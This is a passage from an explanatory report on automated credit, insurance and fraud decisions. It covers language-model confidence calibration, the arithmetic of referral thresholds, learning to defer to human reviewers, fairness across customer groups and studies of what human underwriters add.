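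A system can also misjudge part of a claim and still reach the correct final amount. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 motor, property and health claims, generated from insurance rules and based on real claim materials. The models judged individual rules, such as whether a customer had disclosed something truthfully, with up to 95.5% accuracy. But each claim involved about 23 rules, and the best model got all of them right in only 36.9% of claims. That is close to the result of multiplying the accuracies for 23 rules, since 0.955 to the power of 23 is about 35%. So a system can be confident in each judgement without being confident that all of them are correct.

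In *InsClaimBench*, the six models tested made the right decision on whether to pay in 74% to 80% of claims, compared with 97% for human experts on a sample. The models also reached some correct payouts despite making wrong judgements along the way. These results call for some caution because GPT-5.6-sol, one of the six models, also generated the claims. *InsClaimBench* did not measure the models' confidence, so an insurer can't use it to work out which of the wrong decisions a confidence threshold would have caught.

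### A language model's stated confidence

A firm can ask a language model how sure it is of an answer, but a reply of "95%" is generated text like any other, and nothing guarantees that 95% of the answers given that figure are right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components inside the models. These components do not respond to whether the answer is correct.

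Firms can also measure uncertainty using the probability that the model assigned to each piece of text it produced. This can fail when the mistake is in the source. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) points out that a model that accurately copies a badly scanned number will assign high probabilities to the wrong digits.

A firm has to test a model's confidence the same way it tests a credit score. It can run the model on several hundred documents with known answers, group the model's answers by confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. It needs to repeat the test for each type of document and whenever the supplier changes the model.

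The results on financial documents are discouraging. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared seven measures of confidence on five openly available models and about 20,000 questions. When the models assessed their own answers, they gave between 87% and 94% of the wrong ones a confidence above 80%. For two measures that read the model's internal activity, that share was at most 12%, but a bank that rents a model through a supplier's interface usually can't see that activity.

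Khanmohammadi and colleagues also asked how much work a firm could automate if it accepted errors in 5% of the automated answers. With the best combination of model and measure, it could automate about half of the questions on one set of charts. On English financial documents the best figure was about 10%, and most combinations allowed no automation. These figures use the best cut-off for each model and test, so a firm that has to fix its cut-off in advance may do worse.

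Checks from outside the model can help a great deal. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singaporean bank OCBC tested two models on extracting fields from invoices and advertising orders. Using the models' own confidence signals, a firm could accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of the extracted fields while keeping errors among them to 10%. The share rose to between 49% and 72% when the researchers combined other evidence: whether the text was legible, whether the value appeared where it does in similar documents, whether the sums added up, and whether a second model agreed. Asking the same model five times did not help much, because it often repeated the same wrong answer.

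An error rate of 10% per field is still much too high for payments. If each invoice has ten fields and the errors are independent, about 65% of invoices would contain at least one mistake.

Firms might hope that a model would simply decline to answer when it is unsure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by giving models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a mistake. Answering pays only if the chance *c* of being right satisfies

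*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. The models answered almost every question, even when the penalty was 100. When the researchers instead used the formula and each model's stated confidence to decide when it should answer, all ten models lost fewer points on a set of very hard questions. But they all still scored worse than a system that never answered, which would have scored zero.

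However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence does predict when it will abstain. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a model may abstain more often on questions it finds hard without abstaining more when mistakes become more serious. More capable models are not necessarily better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, and found that training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. So, as with payment agents, separate software should apply the threshold. *AbstentionBench* and the two studies of when models abstain did not use insurance or lending files, and many of the models in this research are small or already old, so a firm can't assume the reported percentages apply to its own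 system.

### Confident mistakes about unfamiliar cases

Measures that rely on a model's own confidence have a serious weakness, because a model can be most confident about the cases it is least equipped to assess.

The arithmetic of a common credit model makes this easy to see. The model adds up weighted facts about the applicant to get a total *z*, and converts it into a probability of default:

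*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Suppose each extra £10,000 of income lowers *z* by 0.5, and nobody in the training data earned more than £100,000. The electrician earns £45,000, so his *z* is about −2.75 and his predicted probability of default is 6%. If someone mistypes his income as £450,000, his *z* falls by about 20 and his predicted probability of default drops to roughly one in ten billion. The error makes the prediction more extreme, so his application would pass even if the bank required a 99.99% predicted chance of repayment for automatic approval.

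More complex models can fail in the same way. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) cites theoretical evidence that certain kinds of neural network are inherently overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, measured the effect on text. They trained small language models to pick out people, organisations and places in US company filings, then tested them on filings, financial news and general tweets. On filings, 34.3% of sentences contained a labelling error, but the rate was below 2% among the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence, so a confidence threshold would have worked very well. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no measure of confidence found a usefully large group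 of correctly labelled ones. On both news and tweets, the answers that one model repeated most consistently were less accurate than some that it repeated less often. General tweets are an extreme test for a model trained on about a thousand sentences from filings, and a bank's new customers will usually differ less from its old ones than tweets do from filings.

To fix this, the bank can measure how familiar a case is separately from how confident the model is. For example, it can put income, age and the other facts on comparable scales, then measure each new case's distance from the ten most similar cases in the training data. The bank does the same for the training cases and finds the distance that only 1% of them exceed. It refers any new case beyond that distance to a person, whatever the model predicts. This check would catch the electrician with the mistyped £450,000, and a person would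 correct the error. Chen (2022), in *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence*, applied a similar idea to credit scoring, separating applicants into a confident and an unconfident set before making any predictions.

Distance from the training data also can't reveal an unusual fact that nobody recorded, such as a broken wrist, or a change in the economy that makes familiar-looking borrowers riskier. Using it to choose cases for human review means referring some people who are unusual in harmless ways. Recent immigrants may be rare in the training data and would then wait longer for a decision, though at least a person would read their files.

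Zheng and colleagues recommend screening for unfamiliar cases first, sending those to people, and using confidence only for the familiar ones. They did not build or test such a screen. A claims pipeline could then check for missing and contradictory documents before it calculates a range for the cost, because even a precise range is useless if it is based on the wrong invoice.

Each extra check adds referrals. If five checks each refer 5% of cases independently, together they refer about 23%. A firm can judge whether the checks are worthwhile by measuring how many errors still pass them. *Show Your Work* (2026), a test of how well language models answer questions about company filings, defines a "confident-wrong rate" as the share of all answers that are wrong but pass every check. An insurer could estimate its own rate by having a handler rework a random sample of the claims its software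 settled alone. It should also report the share of claims it refers, because an insurer that referred every claim would have a rate of zero.

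## Setting the threshold for referral to a person

The electrician's bank refers every application that scores between 4% and 9%. A bank might choose such thresholds out of habit, or to roughly match the number of applications its underwriters can read. It can also calculate them from what a good loan earns, what a default costs and how well its underwriters tell good applicants from bad ones.

### The referral rule

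A lender can automatically approve an application, automatically refuse it, or refer it to a person. It should refer the application when, on average over many similar cases, the result after review, minus the cost of the review, is better than the result of either automatic decision.

Let *p* be the probability of default. The lender gains *G* if the borrower repays, loses *L* if he defaults and pays *c* for a review. The reviewer approves a share *g* of the applicants who would repay and a share *b* of those who would default. The expected results are:

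- Approve: *G*(1 − *p*) − *Lp*
- Refuse: 0
- Refer: *gG*(1 − *p*) − *bLp* − *c*

Referral beats automatic approval when *p* is above

((1 − *g*)*G* + *c*) / ((1 − *g*)*G* + (1 − *b*)*L*)

and it beats automatic refusal when *p* is below

(*gG* − *c*) / (*gG* + *bL*)

These are the two referral thresholds, and the referral band lies between them. If the first is higher than the second, there is no band and the lender should not refer anyone.

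The classic version of this rule comes from Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. In that field, a system "rejects" a case when it declines to decide it, not when it refuses an applicant. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two possible outcomes. If a mistake carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a loss of *c*, the system should reject any case whose probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, it refers every case between 20% and 80% to a person.

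The loan formulas give the same answer if *G* and *L* are both 1 and the reviewer never makes a mistake. Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referred case, so it cannot allow for a reviewer who is more accurate on some cases than on others.

Medicine has a similar rule. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test only if it is between them.

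### A loan with a £30 review

Suppose a different lender earns £800 on a good loan, loses £5,000 on a default and pays £30 for a review. Its underwriter approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 50% of those who would default.

Without review, the lender should approve an application if 800(1 − *p*) is more than 5,000*p*. The break-even probability of default is 800 / 5,800, or 13.8%. With the underwriter available, the formulas give a referral band from 4.3% to 21.4%.

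| Probability of default | Approve | Refuse | Refer | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £626 | £0 | £593 | −£33 |
| 6% | £452 | £0 | £497 | £45 |
| 10% | £220 | £0 | £368 | £148 |
| 14% | −£12 | £0 | £239 | £239 |
| 18% | −£244 | £0 | £110 | £110 |
| 25% | −£650 | £0 | −£115 | −£115 |

The last column compares referral with the better of the two automatic outcomes. The gain from referral is largest near the break-even point, where the lender is least sure which automatic outcome is better.

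Reviewing applicants with a 3% chance of default loses money, even though the underwriter catches some bad loans. Of 100 such applicants, three would default. On average she refuses one and a half of them, which saves £7,500. But she also refuses about ten of the 97 who would have repaid, which costs £7,760, and the reviews cost another £3,000. The lender ends up £3,260 worse off. Among 100 applicants with a 10% chance of default, she prevents five defaults and turns away nine people who would have repaid, so the lender gains £14,800 after paying for the reviews.

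The band depends heavily on the underwriter's ability. If she approves 80% of the bad applicants instead of 50%, it shrinks to between 10.2% and 14.6%. If she approves good and bad applicants at the same rate, it disappears, because her decisions are then no better than a lottery that costs £30 a ticket. For a band to exist at all,

*g* − *b* > *c*(*G* + *L*) / (*GL*)

With these payoffs, she has to approve good applicants at least 4.4 percentage points more often than bad ones. If the lender wrongly assumed she never made a mistake, it would refer everyone between 0.6% and 96.3%.

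The cost of her time matters much less. Doubling it to £60 only narrows the original band to between 5.4% and 20.5%. Measuring *b* is therefore more important for a lender than carefully costing its reviews.

The calculation also assumes that she does equally well at every score. This is unlikely, because a future defaulter who scores 3% probably looks good on paper to her too. The lender should estimate *g* and *b* separately for low, middle and high scores if it has enough past cases.

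The thresholds also depend on good calibration. If borrowers with a predicted default rate of 3% default at a rate of 5%, the lender will approve them automatically even though a review would save more than it costs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of outcome.

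### Counting the customer's loss

The calculation so far includes the lender's £800 in lost profit from a wrongful refusal, but no harm to the applicant. Suppose the lender decides that refusing an applicant who would have repaid does her £400 of harm, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The expected result of an automatic refusal then falls from zero to −400(1 − *p*), and the referral band moves to between 5.7% and 29.3%.

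The upper threshold rises because more of the automatic refusals are now worth checking. The lower one rises too, because someone at 5% would get her loan at once without a review, whereas a reviewer wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. Once the lender counts that harm, it should approve more of the safest applicants automatically.

A lender that leaves the harm out of the calculation has in effect set it at zero, which is harder to defend than using £400, even though nobody can observe that figure and it could be criticised as made up. The lender can start from its customer impact rating, put a range of values on each level and check whether the thresholds change much within the range. Here, a harm of £200 would give an upper threshold of about 25.6%, and £800 would give about 35.8%. If the lender cannot narrow the range further, it could use the higher figure for decisions that are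 hard to undo.

### The value of information

Two applicants with the same score may differ in how much a review could reveal. Suppose the same lender rates two people at 10% and, as before, expects to earn £220 from approving either.

The first has just changed jobs. Her payslip would show that her risk is 3% (three chances in four) or 31% (one chance in four), which average out at 10%. If it shows 3%, the lender approves her and expects to earn £626. If it shows 31%, the lender refuses her and avoids an expected loss of £998. Before anyone opens the payslip, the expected profit is

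(¾ × £626) + (¼ × £0) ≈ £470

Seeing the payslip is therefore worth about £250, or £220 after a £30 review.

The second applicant has had his salary paid into an account at the same bank for six years. The bank would learn nothing new from his payslip, so he would stay at 10%, the expected profit would stay at £220, and the review would waste £30. A threshold based on the score alone would treat the two applicants the same way.

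The uncertainty about the first applicant is material because her risk could be above or below the 13.8% break-even point. But material uncertainty does not always justify a referral. Suppose a third applicant, whose estimated risk is 10%, has a 1% chance of having hidden a large debt that would put his risk at 60%. Discovering the debt would save the lender £2,680 on average, but a 1% chance of saving that much is worth about £27, less than the cost of checking for it.

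A firm can also compare sources of evidence. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent and can pay for either the account's recent transactions or a report on the device used. The transactions may show that paying an unfamiliar shop is normal for this customer, while the device report may show that somebody else is using the account. The bank should pay for a source only if the expected improvement in accuracy is worth the fee.

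A lender does not always need a person to get more information. Software can prompt the first applicant to upload her payslip, then extract her salary and recalculate her risk, for much less than £30. A referral makes sense if somebody has to interpret the answer, such as a self-employed man's explanation of why his income fell last spring. Before widening a referral band, a lender should check whether a better application form would collect the same information.

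### Learning when to defer, and to whom

Instead of setting one threshold by hand, a firm can train software to predict which cases a person would handle better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced this approach, called learning to defer. It usually works in three steps:

1. One model predicts the outcome and the chance that its prediction is wrong.
2. Another model uses past reviews to estimate the chance that each reviewer would get this particular case wrong.
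3. The system gives the case to whoever has the lowest expected cost of error, which may be the first model.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proved that, for any given model, the best policy is to set a threshold on the difference between the model's expected loss and the person's in each case. Referral therefore depends on how well the person is likely to do as well as on the model's confidence. If nobody on the team is likely to do better than the model on a case, the software decides it, however uncertain the model is. If one underwriter reads farm accounts well and another is good at spotting altered bank statements, each can get the files that suit her.

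In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested a simple form of referral on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect damage caused by diabetes. Doctors working alone made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs, and the algorithm on about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, so full automation was not the best choice even though the algorithm had the better average. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs and did much worse than usual on a small set. Leaving the easy photographs to the algorithm also freed doctors to give several opinions on the hard ones.

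Extra opinions may help less with loan applications than with medical photographs. Several doctors looking at a blurred photograph can correct each other's mistakes, but three underwriters reading the same incomplete file can't make up for a missing tax return.

Researchers disagree about whether to train the predicting model and the referral system together. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* found that the best model for deciding every case is generally not the best one to use alongside people. Training the model and the referral system together lets the model specialise in the cases it will decide itself. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that such a model will be worst at the cases it normally refers to people, which it would have to decide anyway if half the team were off sick. A bank that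 must answer applicants every day would probably be safer training the two separately.

Reviewers' decisions also provide limited data to learn from. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that gets human feedback only on the cases it refers, and only after a delay. If the system never sends farm loans to a new underwriter, it can't learn whether she is good at them. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns what each person is good at as work arrives, without exceeding anyone's long-run capacity. Lenders would learn slowly with either method, because it can take a year or more to find out whether an underwriter was right to approve a loan.

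### When there are too few reviewers

The referral band may contain more cases than the staff can review. If 500 applications a day fall between 4.3% and 21.4% and the underwriters can manage 200, the lender should rank the 500 by gain from review and refer the top 200. If the underwriters took the first 200 to arrive, they would spend the morning on cases where review gains £45 and leave afternoon cases where it would gain £239 to the software.

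If the 200th case on the list has a gain of £100, the band shrinks to between 8.1% and 18.3%, the same thresholds the lender would get if each review cost £130 instead of £30. The extra £100 is the value of the underwriter's time in her next-best use. Hiring another underwriter would therefore be worthwhile if she cost less than £100 per review on top of the £30.

When reviews take different amounts of time, the lender should rank cases by gain per hour. Gaining £148 in 15 minutes is a better use of an underwriter's time than gaining £239 in an hour. The gain should include any harm to the customer that the review prevents, or large loans will take priority over people who have no money for food.

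The backlog also changes from hour to hour. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, experts have limited capacity, so whether a case is worth referring depends on how busy the system is at the time. Adjusting referrals in this way is efficient, but it can treat customers inconsistently. An applicant at 20% might get a review on a quiet Tuesday and an automatic refusal on a busy Friday. The lender could avoid this by keeping the upper threshold fixed, because it protects people from automatic refusal, and raising only the lower one when the queue is long. Applicants between the old and new lower thresholds would then get their loans without a review, and the lender would bear any resulting losses.

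### Rules that override the arithmetic

For some decisions, a firm may want a fixed rule whatever the calculation shows. For example, an insurer could decide that software may never refuse life cover. Because such a rule is based on the outcome, it still works when the model is wrong with high confidence, as it might be about the man with heart disease described earlier.

A rule also makes sense when the law requires a person to decide, or when staff can't agree on a value for the harm. The firm can still work out what value the rule implies. Suppose the lender from the loan example reviewed every refusal, including those of applicants with a 60% probability of default. Counting only the lender's own gains and losses, each review of an applicant at 60% would lose £1,242 on average, mainly because the underwriter approves half of the bad applicants. The review would be worthwhile only if a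 wrongful refusal did at least £3,450 of harm. That figure seems too high for an ordinary personal loan, but low for a refusal that might leave a family without life cover.

Most of the £1,242 comes from loans that the underwriter should not have approved, so a stricter standard for these cases would make the rule cheaper. For example, the lender could let her overturn the refusal only if she finds a factual error or new evidence. The insurer could do the same with life cover.

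Fixed rules use up staff time before any ranking begins. If 40 refusals of life cover a month need an hour each, the insurer should set aside 40 hours and rank its other cases for the remaining staff time. Each rule should have an owner who can show that it still prevents serious harm, because a firm that adds a new rule after every complaint will eventually have no staff time left for uncertain cases.

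### Fraud alerts

Fraud teams face all of these problems at once, with many alerts, few analysts and very little actual fraud. Researchers rarely see these teams' data, so *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a public dataset of bank account applications, with decisions by 50 simulated fraud analysts. Some analysts mostly follow the model's score, some consider only a few facts, and some are more likely to wrongly refuse older customers. Each can handle only a limited number of cases per batch.

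The researchers compared three ways of using the analysts in 300 scenarios. The simplest refused the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, gave the next-highest to randomly chosen analysts until none had capacity left, and accepted the rest. The other two used predictions of each analyst's mistakes. One gave each case in turn to the best analyst still available, and the other looked for the best assignment across the whole batch.

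Assigning a whole batch of alerts together can, in principle, give much better results than assigning them one at a time. Suppose Ana would get the first alert right 95% of the time and the second 90%, while Ben would get them right 90% and 60% of the time. Each can take only one. A system that assigns the alerts in order gives the first to Ana and leaves the second for Ben, so the expected number of right answers is 1.55. Swapping the assignments raises it to 1.80.

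In FiFAR's tests with the full range of analysts, though, the simplest method, random assignment, worked best. The model alone had a loss of 918, a weighted count of its errors. Random assignment to analysts reduced this to between 746 and 768, while the two methods that modelled the analysts scored between 765 and 790. FiFAR suggests that the training data contained too few frauds to learn which analysts were good at catching them. Predicting analysts' individual mistakes did help when every analyst mostly followed the model's score. The best-assignment method then scored between 783 and 810, against 813 to 816 for random assignment.

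The 2024 study by Alves, Leitão and colleagues had more success with the same kind of applications and teams of nine simulated analysts, reporting an average 8.4% reduction in the cost of errors. With each missed fraud counted as 1, errors in one typical setting cost 3.19 per 100 alerts, compared with 3.5 for random assignment and 4.01 for the model alone. But in one of the six settings, the method was no better than random assignment. A bank should therefore test such a system against random assignment before paying for it, particularly since real analysts may be harder to predict than simulated ones.

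Specialised assignment can also be unfair to staff. If the best analyst gets the hardest alerts, her error rate will rise and she may look worse than her colleagues. The 2024 study suggests occasionally giving everyone randomly assigned cases, which would allow fair comparisons and show whether people's skills have changed.

Both studies also depend on how they weigh a missed fraud against an honest person refused an account. FiFAR's weights make one missed fraud as bad as about 19 wrongful refusals. That figure comes from a target of wrongly flagging no more than 5% of honest applicants, not from the harm to those people. Only 1.1% of the applications are fraudulent, so if the simplest method refuses the top-scoring 5%, at least 78 of every 100 people it refuses are honest, even if it catches every fraud.

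With a weight of 19, meaning that one missed fraud is as bad as 19 wrongful refusals, software should refuse anyone whose probability of fraud is above about 5%. With a weight of five, the threshold would be 17%. People who can't open an account may be unable to receive wages, so a bank should choose this weight deliberately before deciding which analyst gets which alert.

### What referral does to different groups

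Applying the same thresholds to everyone can still lead to unequal treatment of customer groups, because people with short credit histories, such as recent immigrants and young people, may be referred more often.

Whether referral helps these applicants depends on what would have happened without it. In the loan example, applicants with a default risk between 4.3% and 13.8% would otherwise have been approved. A review can only delay their loan or take it away, and it refuses 10% of those who would have repaid. Applicants between 13.8% and 21.4% would otherwise have been refused, and the review approves 90% of those who would repay. A lender that reports only the total number of referrals from each group can't tell whether it is helping or obstructing them, so it should count referrals on each side of the break-even point separately.

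People who are not referred can also lose out. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used five sets of images and text to test models that decide only when they are confident. Setting aside the uncertain cases made the remaining decisions more accurate on average, but mostly helped the groups the models already handled well. In one language task, letting the model set aside half of the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a set of photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

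This happens when a model makes high-confidence mistakes about a group, because a confidence threshold removes only the low-confidence ones. None of the data were financial, but a lender could have the same problem if its model learned to treat an address in a poor area as near-certain evidence of default.

Later results on other data are mixed. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a set of tests for fairness methods, found that leaving uncertain cases undecided reduced errors but did not make outcomes more balanced between groups. On five of its six fairness measures, methods that decided every case did best. In FiFAR, the model alone wrongly refused customers aged 50 or over about three times as often as younger ones. Simple referral by score widened the gap slightly. The best-assignment method usually left it about the same or narrowed it a little, so the method with the fewest costly errors was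 not the fairest.

Unequal referral may also be unlawful. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) apply the UK's Equality Act 2010 to a hypothetical lender that uses an uncertainty threshold for consumer credit. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and the firm can't justify it. They argue that sending under-represented applicants to a slower and less consistent manual process could be such a disadvantage. The lender would then have to show that the threshold was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrongful refusals, and that less discriminatory alternatives would not achieve it. A court might disagree with this argument, especially where the manual process gives people loans that software would have refused.

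They list three alternatives:

- recalibrating the model
- using different thresholds for different groups
- showing reviewers the model's prediction with a warning that it is uncertain

The warning makes sense in the system the researchers studied, where a person decides every case and the software hides its uncertain predictions. They prefer it on legal grounds but say it is unclear whether it improves decisions. It would do little in a pipeline that approves some people in seconds and makes others wait three days. Setting different thresholds for different groups could also create legal problems, since treating someone less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, which firms generally cannot justify.

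Researchers have also developed technical remedies since 2020. Jones and colleagues trained models to perform about equally well for every group before any referral. Letting those models leave uncertain cases undecided then improved accuracy for every group. This method requires knowing the group of each person in the training data, but many lenders don't record ethnic origin.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that refers predictions to a person if they look unfair, as well as if they are uncertain. The system first checks whether the applicant belongs to a group that the model seems to treat badly, such as people of one ethnic group with a particular level of education. It then compares the applicant with similar people inside and outside a favoured group. If those in the favoured group got much better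 outcomes, the system refers a confident prediction to a person and explains why. The explanation shows the reviewer what to look for, which an uncertainty score alone would not.

Lenders et al. report smaller differences between groups among the cases that the system decides itself. For the cases it refers to a person, the result depends on the reviewer. When a prediction seems both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses it without human review. A bank would do better to refer these cases too, because they give it the most reason to doubt the model.

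Small groups remain a problem for all these methods. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have designed systems that balance referrals across groups, but usually check only broad ones. A bank might refer 20% of women, of men and of each ethnic group, yet 60% of older women from one minority. The paper's own method uses evidence from the broader groups to decide cases from small ones, and declines to predict only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This avoids penalising people because few others are like them, but it assumes that the broader group is a good guide to them, which may not be true for people with unusual lives.

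Better evidence may help these applicants more than a different threshold would. If recent immigrants score between 8% and 20% because the lender cannot see their foreign credit records, a rent history might lower many of their scores to 3%. The lender could request it on the application form, and those applicants would get their loans as quickly as everyone else.

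## What reviewers add, and how to organise their work

In the previous section's referral formula, the underwriter approved 90% of the applicants who would repay and 50% of those who would default. Those figures were illustrative. Only a few studies have measured what reviewers add to a credit model, and the results differ, largely because the reviewers had different information and incentives.

### Lending studies that disagree

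Suppliers that let business customers pay later are lenders too, and many use software to decide how much credit to give. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports an experiment on such lenders, all clients of the credit-scoring company Credit2B. The company's model estimates how likely each borrower is to pay on time and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders got an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Credit2B told them to use it if they had private information about the borrower.

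Costello, Down and Mehta's working paper *Machine + Man* (2019) covers 428 lenders and close to 500,000 borrowers. Lenders with the slider moved further from the recommended limits than the others, without lending more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and shifted credit towards borrowers with lower scores. Over the next two months, late payments to these lenders still fell by 13% more than late payments to the others.

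The improvement came mainly from private companies with no public accounts and no social media. For listed companies, and for private ones on social media, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. This makes sense if the lenders' advantage was information the model lacked. For example, a supplier who takes a small firm's orders every week may know that the firm has just won a big contract.

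The test lasted only two months, though, and trade credit carries no interest, so the results may not apply to bank loans. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board. The findings on competition are less clear. The working paper found that discretion led to worse payment records among borrowers with many lenders, possibly because suppliers accepted more risk to win sales. The published abstract reports that the slider's effects were stronger in competitive markets, but does not separate the effects on risk from those on sales.

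Human judgement did worse in a larger experiment on consumer loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a US car lender that randomly assigned each application to software or an underwriter. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. According to the researchers' 2021 slides, about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. The underwriters' loans made a profit of 26.4%, and the software's made 2.7 percentage points more.

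Incentives explain part of the gap. The lender bids against others for each loan, and it restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win bids had a reason to approve risky borrowers just below that threshold, at low interest rates. Just below the threshold, the software's loans were 8 percentage points less likely than the underwriters' to default within three years. The software also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest overall, so customers probably paid for some of its extra profit.

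The underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones. This counts against the common view that people should take the hard cases. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, for example, concluded from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

Both findings can be right, because cases can be hard for different reasons. Jansen and colleagues define complexity by how inaccurate default forecasts tend to be. When a case is hard because it means weighing forty facts already on file, an underwriter has no obvious advantage over software. Costello's lenders helped most when the model had little data about a borrower and the lender could know more. A firm should therefore refer cases where a person can find out more, which is the same test as for material uncertainty.

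*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers both added and destroyed value at one Chinese lender to small businesses. The lender automated its decisions in 2021, but after regulators capped interest rates, the software rejected so many applicants that the lender brought back loan officers in 2023. An officer reads the AI's report, interviews the applicant for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

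For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officers' terms with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. On average, the officers lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they raised it on 52% of loans. They did better when they used soft information (facts that are hard to put in a database, such as why somebody is suing the borrower). They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or no experience of the borrower's industry. These are correlations, so the soft information may not have caused the better results.

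### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias makes a reviewer follow the system when it is wrong. She can also overrule it when it is right. Algorithm aversion is a general reluctance to take software's advice.

Suppose a system makes the right yes-or-no decision in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 40 of its 100 errors, which sounds useful. But if she also overturns 5% of its correct decisions, she adds 45 new errors, and the number of right decisions falls to 895. She improves the result only if

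*h* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *h* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that she overturns. If a worse system made 200 errors, the same reviewer would correct 80 and add 40. If a better one made 50, she would correct 20 and add about 48. So after a firm upgrades its model, a reviewer who used to reduce the number of errors may start to increase it, even if *h* and *w* stay the same.

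This may help to explain the results of the best-known review of the subject, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising in creating content and in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI alone. The review dates from 2024, so its experiments tested older systems than banks and insurers now use. It also covers many kinds of task, so its average can't predict how well a particular underwriting team will do.

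Reviewers can develop automation bias for understandable reasons. After 200 files in which the software was right, a reviewer has some reason to stop checking. The software may let her agree with one click but require a written explanation if she disagrees. She may also expect more blame for a bad loan she approved against the software's advice than for one it recommended.

People can absorb a system's biases in this way. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington study in which 528 people screened job applicants with simulated AI advice. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, even when it was moderate. But the candidates were equally qualified, so even a careful reviewer could not have told from their files that the advice was wrong.

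The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied professionals whose pay depended on their choices. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 of them in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. The "borrowers" were 528 members of the public. Each had received about €4.30 in a game, which tripled the money, and had then decided how much to return to the lender. The bankers chose one borrower from each of 12 pairs and earned what one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The human resources staff made similar choices about who would do best at adding up numbers.

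Some professionals worked alone, some with a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and some with a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told them which AI they had. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. But even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and those with an AI earned no more than those without.

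The advice still affected who got chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the professionals, who followed the AI too little to benefit from its accuracy, still followed it enough to pass on its bias.

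The experiment is better evidence about bias than about loan review. The professionals in it had only six facts about each applicant and could not request more information, such as a tax return, as a real underwriter can.

### What newer studies add

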